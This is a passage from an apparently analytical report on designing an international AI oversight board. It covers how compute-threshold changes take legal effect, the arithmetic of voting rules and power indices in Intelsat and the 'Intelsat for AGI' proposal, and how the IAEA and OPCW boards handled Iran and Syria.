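The state that opposes the cut would have the most options under the Chemical Weapons Convention procedure. It could send the question to the plenary by objecting before the end of March. If the plenary met on 1 December 2028 and adopted the cut that day, the new threshold would take effect around the end of May 2029, long after the planned run began. The state could also argue that a tenfold cut is too large to count as a technical change, and the plenary would have to decide that too.

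The Montreal route looks fastest when measured from the vote, but the Protocol also requires the secretariat to circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. So the engineers would need their figure ready by July 2027, a year before it took effect.

Waiting periods matter more for a compute threshold than for many other technical rules, because the computation needed to achieve a given result keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, after the IMO route's sixteen months, a run at the new limit of 10²³ FLOP could achieve what took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP on the day of the vote, so the cut would have lost much of its effect before it came into force.

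Announcing the date months ahead would also give developers a reason to start large training runs before the limit changed. A company could start its largest run in June and still have it going when the limit fell in July. The treaty would need to specify whether a new limit applies to runs already under way, and a short halt on runs between the old and new limits might be worth including.

### Whether the decision becomes national law

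Countries differ in how easily a board's decision takes effect in domestic law. The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to certain decisions of international organisations once the government has published them. The United States is much more cautious, as a dispute about methyl bromide showed.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on that pesticide exempts uses that the parties agree are critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and imports and the rest from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising its use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it believed American companies already held large stocks and that the EPA had ignored the parties'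 conditions.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the group. It held that the parties' later decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce, even though 189 countries had reached them by consensus. Treating them as law would have raised serious constitutional problems, because Congress might then have handed law-making power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court instead treated the decisions as political commitments. It compared them to an agreement among members of a fuel-saving treaty to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour, which nobody would think had changed American law.

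The court did not decide whether an adjustment would be enforceable, because both sides accepted that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. Congress had expressly included adjustments when it defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the provision on critical uses was only an agreement to agree later. The judges might view a treaty differently if it stated a compute threshold, a formula for changing it and a duty to apply the new figure.

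Congress could try to make such changes automatic by defining the legal limit as whatever figure the board had most recently adopted. Someone would probably challenge that law on the constitutional grounds that worried the court. Congress could instead write a fixed version of the rule into the statute, as it did for methyl bromide when it told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A compute threshold fixed this way would be safer in court, but lowering it from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would require a new act of Congress.

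A better method might be to let an American agency set the threshold, within limits fixed by Congress, and require it to consider the board's figure. The agency might act in months, and its authority would come from Congress. But the board would then depend on the agency to act, and a new administration could appoint people who didn't want to.

These difficulties would not excuse the United States, because under international law a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If the board had lowered the threshold by a binding decision and Congress had not acted, an American developer could train a model lawfully under US law while the United States was in breach of the treaty.

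### What a recommendation can still achieve

Recommendations are sometimes more effective than their legal status suggests. In the methyl bromide case, the EPA treated many of the parties' conditions as advice but kept to their figures for total use and new production. One case is weak evidence, and the figures were more closely tied to the treaty's text than the conditions were. Still, a number is easier to apply than an instruction to take stocks into account, and other countries can more easily see when a government has exceeded it.

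A recommendation can also start an operation that all members then have to fund. The peacekeeping force that the UN sent to the Middle East in 1956 began with General Assembly resolutions and needed the consent of the countries concerned. The International Court of Justice still found that members had to pay their shares of its cost. An AI board without power to order inspections could recommend monitoring data centres in countries that agreed to it. If the treaty gave the organisation budget powers like the UN's, a country that refused inspectors could still have to help pay for them elsewhere.

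Other laws can give a board's recommendation legal force. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, writes food standards that no country has to adopt. Under World Trade Organization rules, however, food safety measures that conform to those standards are presumed lawful, which helps a government defend them in a trade dispute. Governments could similarly make an AI board's recommended threshold a condition for buying a model or exporting advanced chips.

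The weakness of a recommendation is that governments can ignore it when they have the most to lose by complying. If most countries stopped at 10²³ FLOP, a country that allowed runs of 10²⁴ could gain a larger advantage over them. A board could reduce this problem by recommending the lower threshold and starting the procedure to make it binding on the same day. Willing governments could apply it at once, and the others would know when they would have to follow unless there were enough objections.

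## How do voting rules decide who controls a board?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe the basic trade-off in choosing a voting rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A group that decides by a small majority imposes losses on the members it outvotes. These losses shrink as the required majority rises, and they disappear under unanimity because no member has to accept a decision it opposes. But bargaining becomes harder, since supporters must win over more members and the last few can demand large concessions for their votes. Buchanan and Tullock thought a group should choose the majority that minimizes the sum of these losses and the effort of bargaining, which would differ from subject to subject. An AI board might reasonably require a simple majority to approve its travel budget and a larger one to ban a kind of training.

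### How much a higher majority slows a board

Suppose a board has 15 members, and each approves a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least q yes votes is the sum of C(15, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁵⁻ᵏ over k from q to 15, where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 15. The last column of the table assumes that one particular member will vote no.

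| Votes needed | Chance that the proposal passes | Chance that it passes over one member's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 93.9% | 87.0% |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 3.5% | 0% |

Moving from a simple majority to a two-thirds rule lowers the chance of passing only slightly here because the proposal is popular. If each member instead approved with probability 0.6, the same change would lower the chance from 79% to 40%. A two-thirds rule therefore has the most effect on contested proposals, which are also the ones where a minority most wants protection.

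In practice, members' votes depend on one another. Allies consult each other, and a government that buys its chips from the United States may hesitate to vote against it. Suppose the 15 members include two blocs of five that always vote together, and five members who decide alone. Each bloc and each independent member still approves with probability 0.8. The chance of passing is about 94% under a simple majority, 74% under two-thirds and 21% under unanimity. Blocs make it harder to pass a decision under either majority rule, because losing one bloc removes five votes at once. They make unanimity six times as likely, because it requires only seven separate approvals instead of 15.

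If the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, always voted on opposite sides, their votes would cancel out, and a proposal would need the votes of seven of the other thirteen members to reach eight. The two countries would then have no influence through their own votes, though they could still have a lot through their allies' votes.

Members also adapt to the rule. Under unanimity, sponsors would weaken a proposal until every government could accept it, so a real board would pass far more than 3.5% of its proposals, but many of them would do less. The model is useful for comparing rules but doesn't forecast how a real board would vote.

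### Members who abstain or stay away

WAICO counts only members present and voting, so the number of votes needed depends on how many members vote. With 29 members, a decision without consensus would need 20 votes if everyone voted, but only 14 if only the quorum of 20 attended and voted.

At such a meeting, one abstention could decide the outcome. With 13 votes for and seven against, a proposal gets 65% of the vote and fails. If one of the seven opponents abstains, it gets 13 of 19 votes, or 68%, and passes. If eight of the 20 abstained, eight votes would be enough to pass a decision for an organisation of 29 members. To prevent this, drafters could also require a minimum number of votes in favour, such as a majority of all members.

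Opponents can also block decisions by denying the board a quorum, which is 20 of its 29 members. Ten members could defeat a proposal by voting against it at a full meeting, and the same ten could prevent any decision by staying away, since only 19 members would remain.

If WAICO began with only three members, any two that agreed could decide everything, whether or not the third attended. The quorum and the number of votes needed rise as states join. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July 2026, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). With all 38 founding members that China counted by November, the quorum would be 26, and a decision at the smallest valid meeting would need 18 votes if nobody abstained.

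### Weighted votes at Intelsat

WAICO gives every member one vote. Other organisations weight votes, usually by how much each member pays or uses the service. AI researchers have closely studied one such organisation, Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could have built the network alone, but preferred a partnership because it wanted influence in developing countries and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

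At first, a committee ran Intelsat under temporary rules. Each member had votes equal to its percentage share of the costs. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement limited the new members' initial shares to 17% in total, so the United States would keep at least 50.6%.

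The committee tried to decide unanimously. If it couldn't, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, and the United States had that majority by itself. But the United States still needed other members present to hold a valid meeting, because a quorum required the largest member's votes plus at least 8.5 more.

For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the United States, the largest member, had. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee still hadn't decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the choice of satellite, budget categories, contracts and launches. Britain's 8.4 votes would have fallen just short of that margin, but Canada, Australia and Japan could meet it together. The European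 members could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days but couldn't stop them if those three countries voted with the United States.

The drafters left so little margin that the first new member to join would have reduced the three allies' combined share below 8.5. The allies would then have needed one more small partner.

Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and created a Board of Governors. Article IX of the new agreement, reproduced in JAXA's *Space Law*, set a target of about twenty governors representing large investors or groups of smaller ones. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five members each, however little those members had invested. Votes depended mainly on how much a member used the satellites for international calls, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the United States had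 been entitled to 50% on a board of 24, each of the other 23 governors would have gained about 0.43 percentage points, a large increase for a governor with 1% but a small one for a governor with 10%.

The Board still had to seek unanimity first. Otherwise there were two ways to pass a substantive decision:

- at least four governors in favour, with two-thirds of the weighted votes between them; or
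- all but three of the governors in favour, whatever their votes added up to.

A governor with 40% of the vote could block the first route on its own, because the others had only 60%. But on a board of 24, any 21 governors could use the second route to overrule it. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of stopping a decision, while under the temporary rules it had needed none.

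Each governor had one vote on procedural questions, and a simple majority decided. The chair ruled on whether a question was procedural, and governors could overturn that ruling with a two-thirds majority of those voting, again with one vote each. A large investor could have lost its weighted votes on a borderline question if the chair called it procedural and enough small investors agreed.

Forethought's history reports that Intelsat's early committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting weights could still have mattered, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has good reason to compromise beforehand.

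### Who could block a decision in "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Member governments would jointly own a project to build AGI and would ban other frontier training runs. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. The proposal would reserve 10% for countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models themselves, and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

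Votes are weighted by equity and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would decide ordinary matters alone. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the organisation could change that limit. Both powers may count as ordinary matters, because neither appears on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. The list does include enforcement and amendments, but if the powers fall under neither, the United States could lower the limit and then refuse another member's training run without anyone else's vote.

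The main proposal requires major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together would have at most 48% of the equity. Whether anyone could block the United States depends on which equity carries votes. Companies can own equity but can't vote, and the proposal doesn't settle whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.

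| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | What the US would need to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only (67 points) | 77.6% | Nothing more |
| Founders and the reserved 10 points (77) | 67.5% | Nothing more |
| Founders and all 23 points for sale, if countries buy them (90) | 57.8% | Another 8 points |
| All equity (100) | 52.0% | Another 14.7 points |

The first row applies to the project's early days, before it has sold any shares, if the reserved equity has no votes. It also applies later, if companies have bought all the shares on offer. In both cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes, and only the requirement for the founders' agreement would restrain it. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits that requirement. Under that draft, the United States could choose the AI's values and decide when to deploy it without any ally's consent,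 during the period when the first important decisions would probably come up.

The result is nearly the opposite if "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody can vote. The founders' 67 points would then barely be enough, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. A treaty should include a sentence stating which shares count.

The proposal suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Six founders would have to agree to a major decision, so any four of the eight US allies could block it. But an ally might not have a seat, because the board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight allies divided their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%, but if they divided it in proportion to the size of their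 economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1%.

Forethought also proposes that the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches in the data centres. A government that could use a switch without the others' consent might have more influence through the switch than through its votes.

### Measuring voting power

A member's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The largest member can win with either of the others, and those two can't win without it. The member with one vote therefore has as much influence over the outcome as the member with 49.

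The Banzhaf index measures this by counting how many of all the possible winning combinations of yes votes depend on each member. A member is critical to a winning combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. If ηᵢ is the number of combinations in which member i is critical, its index is βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ). In the example, the largest member is critical three times and the others once each, so the indices are 60%, 20% and 20%.

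A member can have votes and still score zero on a voting power index. From 1958 to 1972, in the council of what is now the European Union, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The council needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass a proposal. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

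Something similar could happen to a large investor in "Intelsat for AGI". Suppose China bought all 23 points of equity on sale, the reserved 10 points carried no votes, and the eight allied founders had 1.875 points each. A major decision would need 60 of the 90 votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States and any five allies would meet both requirements, with 61.4 votes, and no combination without the United States could reach 60. China would get a share of the profits and a seat at meetings, but its index would be zero because its 23 votes could never change the outcome of a major decision.

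The table gives the index for the founders when only their equity carries votes, again with the allies' 15 points divided equally.

| Rule | United States | Each of the eight allies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision, appendix text (two-thirds of the votes) | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision, main proposal (also six of nine founders) | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Major decision, if two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity | 11.1% | 11.1% |

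In the third row, there are 93 possible groups of at least five of the eight allies, and the United States is critical in all of them. An ally is critical when exactly four of the other seven agree, which can happen in 35 ways. So the American index is 93 / (93 + 8 × 35), or 24.9%.

If the reserved 10 points carried votes and their owners voted together, China, with 23 points, would gain some influence on major decisions. Its voting power index would be 7.0%, still below the 8.1% of an ally with fewer than two points. Changing who must agree can therefore matter more than changing how many votes each member has.

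The same method can roughly estimate voting power on Intelsat's Board after 1973. In a simplified version where one governor holds 40% of the vote and 23 others share the rest equally, the largest governor has a power index of about 27% and each of the others has about 3.2%. Under the temporary rules, the United States would have had an index of 100% on ordinary matters once a meeting had its quorum.

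Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the index for all 191 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose votes mostly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF's Board of Governors. When a decision needs half of the votes, its index is 23.26%, because no other member has nearly as many votes. When a decision needs 85%, as some important ones do, its index drops to 2.90%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's.

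Yet the United States is the only country that can block any decision requiring an 85% majority on its own. The index doesn't show this because it measures each member's share of total influence, and under an 85% rule nearly every large member is critical to nearly every winning combination. A board designer should therefore look separately at who can block a decision and who can help pass one.

Petróczy found that members' power indices come closest to their shares of the votes when a decision needs 58% or 59% of the votes. At 58%, only about 26% of all possible combinations of members can pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority. A government that wanted its votes to match its influence would therefore have to accept a board that acted less often.

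All these figures are calculated by treating every combination of votes as equally likely, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the probability that a member's arrival makes a coalition win when members join in random order. The two indices can differ widely. In Petróczy's example, one voter has 20% of the votes and 100 small voters share the rest. Under a simple majority, the large voter's Banzhaf index is 74% and its Shapley–Shubik index is 25%.

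According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), the Banzhaf index fits a member that wants to influence the outcome, while the Shapley–Shubik index fits members that compete for shares of a prize. Setting a compute threshold seems closer to the first case, and dividing profits from AGI closer to the second. "Intelsat for AGI" would do both, so it might be worth calculating both indices.

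Neither index accounts for which members are politically willing to vote together. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) shows how the Banzhaf index changes when certain members refuse to do so, and in one example a member has more power than another with more votes. For an AI board, the most important pair would be the United States and China. An analyst could compute the index once with all combinations allowed and once without those in which the two countries vote together, and rely only on conclusions that hold in both cases.

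### Vetoes and majorities by group

A veto is the simplest way to protect a particular state. On the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members has one. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* puts the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, at about 16.7% for each permanent member, roughly ten times the 1.65% for each elected member.

In MIRI's fifteen-member council, where the same five states would have no veto, every member's voting-power index would be one-fifteenth, or 6.7%. That is less than half of what each permanent member has on the Security Council and four times what each elected member has there.

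In the earlier model, the Security Council's five vetoes block far more decisions than its nine-vote threshold does. If each of the 15 members approves a proposal with probability 0.8, at least nine approve it about 98% of the time. Requiring all five permanent members to be among them cuts the chance to about 33%.

A treaty can protect a group without giving each member a veto by requiring a separate majority within the group. The Montreal Protocol does this for developing and developed countries, and the International Seabed Authority also uses group voting. Suppose six of an AI board's 30 members have large AI industries, and a decision needs a majority of both those six and the other 24. Three of the six could block a decision, but one or two could not. Each of the six would have a Banzhaf index of about 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for each of the others. But the treaty would have to define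 a large AI industry, and states near the boundary would argue about the definition because moving into the smaller group would more than double their power.

In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states are needed to block a proposal on population alone. Without this rule, Germany, France and Italy could do so together, because they have nearly half of the EU's people. Intelsat's second route similarly prevented a few large members from blocking what nearly all the others supported.

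This kind of rule might suit an AI board better than individual vetoes. The United States and China could together hold enough weighted votes to stop most proposals, but they would need two or three other governments to join them in stopping one that the rest of the board supported. It is harder to say whether either country would join the agreement on those terms.

### What the record of other organisations shows

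States often give up their individual vetoes and accept collective voting, which political scientists call "pooling". *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) reports Blake and Payton's totals for 266 international organisations as they stood in 2004: 44% had majority voting, 18% had weighted voting and 35% required unanimity or consensus. An AI board with majority voting would therefore not be unusual in form. But the totals count a small fisheries commission the same as the UN, so they don't show how often states accept majority votes on matters as sensitive as military technology.

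Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish pooling, in which states give up their vetoes and decide jointly, from delegation, in which they give tasks to an international staff or another agent. They compared a single cross-section of organisations, focusing on the number of members and the range of subjects. In their theory, states delegate to make cooperation easier, since it gets harder as an organisation becomes larger and broader. When deciding whether to pool, each state weighs the gain from faster decisions against the loss of its veto. This suggests that a government could readily let inspectors examine data centres and still refuse to let a majority set its compute threshold.

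Sommerer and colleagues tested whether such rules affect how many decisions organisations make. They collected tens of thousands of decisions made by the main bodies of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Because some organisations pass hundreds of decisions a year and others only a few, they measured the annual growth in each organisation's number of decisions. They compared this growth under different degrees of pooling, delegation and access for outsiders such as companies, scientists and campaign groups.

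Sommerer and colleagues found that more pooling went with faster long-run growth in decisions, even after they allowed for the other features. Delegation and outside access had no similar effect on their own. Where pooling was high, access went with more growth, perhaps because outsiders' information is more useful when no single government can veto decisions based on it. The effect of delegation also depended on how much access outsiders had.

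The result fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that requiring larger majorities makes decisions harder to reach. It is weaker evidence that majority voting would make an AI board effective. States that already agree on a great deal may be more willing to accept majority voting and also pass more decisions, in which case the rule might contribute little. Following the same organisations for three decades helps address this, because some changed their rules during that time, but they may have done so because their members had started to agree more. The measure also counts a minor administrative resolution the same as a decision that changes what governments do, and it does not show whether members complied.

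Formal rules may also differ from how members behave. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus, which she argues made decisions more opaque. Consensus leaves no count of who was for and against, so a government can give way without its voters noticing, and a powerful government can press its case without having to win a recorded vote. Researchers who code an organisation as "majority" or "consensus" can't easily tell whether members agreed freely or gave in because they expected to lose.

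Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found a link between members' political systems and an organisation's design only in general-purpose organisations, which deal with many subjects. They found no such link in organisations with a specific task, although many researchers had expected democracies to accept majority voting and independent staff more readily than autocracies. An AI regulator would have a specific task, so having both democracies and autocracies as members need not rule out majority voting. But advanced AI affects trade, defence and domestic security, so governments might treat a board that controls it more like a general-purpose organisation, despite its narrow mandate.

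## How have existing boards handled suspected violations?

Drafters of AI agreements copy the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) more than any other agencies. The boards of both can outvote a member. When Iran would not cooperate with the IAEA and Syria would not cooperate with the OPCW, each agency found enough votes to condemn the government but had little power to make it comply.

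### What the IAEA's Board can do

Of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board of Governors, 13 have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), and the plenary elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Under the IAEA's statute, each member has one vote and none has a veto. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, but the budget needs two-thirds.

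Under Article XII of the IAEA statute, inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it must call on the state to correct the violation and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership rights, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote in the plenary.

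These penalties made more sense in 1956, when governments expected the IAEA to supply much of the world's nuclear fuel. They have little effect on a country that builds its own centrifuges. An AI board would have the same problem if its main penalty were to withdraw technical help from a country that already had its own chips and engineers.

The Board has a stronger power under the safeguards agreements, in which states declare their nuclear material and agree to admit inspectors. It can decide that a step is "essential and urgent" for checking that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The state is then supposed to take it without delay, even if it has formally disputed the demand. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board listed five of its resolutions since 2020 calling for such steps, and regretted that Iran had still not cooperated.

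### Iran before the Board

The table covers the Board's main votes on Iran in two periods, 2005–06 and 2025–26.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | Russia and China | What the Board decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Abstained | Found non-compliance but set no date for reporting it | Iran threatened to end voluntary cooperation |
| 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | In favour | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Iran ended voluntary inspections and began enrichment tests |
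| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Against | Found non-compliance again but postponed the report | Iran announced a new enrichment site; Israel attacked the next day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Against | Demanded information on enriched uranium and bombed sites | Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Against | Regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance | Iran gave inspectors no access to any facility that summer |
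| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Against | Reported Iran to the Security Council | The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November |

The IAEA Board voted on a resolution about Iran in 2005, more than two years after the Director General first reported secret nuclear work there. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, the Board usually adopts such resolutions by consensus, so the vote showed that it was divided. Britain, France and Germany had wanted to send the case to the Security Council immediately, but they dropped that plan to win support from governments that wanted more time for diplomacy.

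Russia and China changed their position in early 2006. Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, describes a compromise in which the Security Council would receive the case but not decide whether to act until after the Board's March meeting. Iran responded by ending inspections it had accepted voluntarily and having the agency remove cameras that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. A week after the Board's vote, Iran fed uranium gas into a centrifuge.

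Several of the Board's demands in 2006, including a halt to enrichment, went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement, so Iran could refuse them without breaching it. The Security Council then made the halt a legal obligation and imposed sanctions when Iran kept enriching. Wasil and colleagues link those sanctions, and years of negotiation, to the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and more inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later reduced its compliance.

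The second finding of non-compliance concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports a vote of 19 to three with 11 abstentions, and DW adds that two members did not vote. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since.

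In November 2025 the IAEA Board asked Iran to account for its enriched uranium and the damaged sites. The resolution passed by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of those sites would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

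The Board took 15 months to report its June 2025 finding, although the statute required it to report. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the September 2026 resolution admitted that the Board had repeatedly deferred a mandatory duty. They said it had wanted to give Iran time to change course. A treaty clause that a board "shall" report a violation may therefore not be enough to produce a prompt report. A drafter could require the director-general to send the report automatically after, say, 30 days, unless the board voted to delay it.

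The Security Council met on the referral of Iran on 27 October 2026, but Russia and China can veto new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the agency still can't verify where it is.

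### What the Iran votes show about majorities and penalties

All six resolutions would have passed even if the statute had required a majority of the whole Board (18 votes). If it had required two-thirds of the whole Board (24 votes), only the February 2006 resolution would have passed. The findings of non-compliance in 2005 and June 2025 would both have failed because so many members abstained.

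A finding that passes this way may carry less political weight. In 2006, Russia and China voted yes, and sanctions followed within the year. In 2026, the resolution received 23 votes, but Russia and China, the two governments that mattered most at the next stage, opposed it. An AI board that had to send violations to the Security Council would be in an even worse position, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

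It is hard to know what the June 2025 finding would have achieved without the bombing. Iran's ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". The Western governments replied that the Director General saw no technical obstacle. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister also complained that the Board had given political cover to the attacks. But the bombing can't be the whole explanation for Iran's reduced cooperation, because Iran also reduced its cooperation after the 2006 vote, when it had not been bombed.

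Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal let a participant complain of serious non-performance, after which the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This is called reverse voting, and it meant that any permanent member could block the vote to keep sanctions off. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China deny that this was legally valid, so the sanctions were formally restored, but not every country accepts that it must apply them.

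### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

The plenary elects the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council. The OPCW says the council generally works by consensus, but it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 votes.

The rule is different for a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of violating it sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive and has no right to refuse them.

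The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it.

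No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty's rules may explain why. The requesting state must provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. The inspected state may protect sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site. If they find nothing, the inspected state looks innocent. The Executive Council also reviews whether the request was an abuse and can consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost.

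A government may also fear that its rival will request an inspection in return. The government usually has a milder option, such as asking through the Council for an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. This seems reasonable for a suspected factory or storage site, where inspectors would have had something to find. An inspection would have been less useful for establishing who carried out the attack. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the power to request these inspections will stop deterring violations if nobody uses it, but there is no good way to test this, because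 a state that was deterred would leave no violation to find.

The IAEA's experience suggests that an agency may be more willing than a government to request an inspection. In 1993 its Director General requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could let its chief inspector, as well as the parties, request a challenge inspection. More suspicions would probably lead to a request, though a government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

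### How the OPCW's members voted on Syria

Until late 2017, a joint panel of the UN and the OPCW investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The panel needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia vetoed the renewal. Governments that wanted the work to continue took the question to the OPCW's plenary, where no state has a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the plenary can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide.

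In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the Convention gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. No court ruled on the objection, and the OPCW went ahead.

In April 2020 a new team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. That decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed, against three, with nine abstentions. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the plenary voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote in both bodies, stand for election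 to the Council and hold office in the plenary.

Neither plenary vote would have passed if the Convention had required yes votes from a majority of all 193 parties, or 97. But more than half of all Board members supported each of the Iran resolutions.

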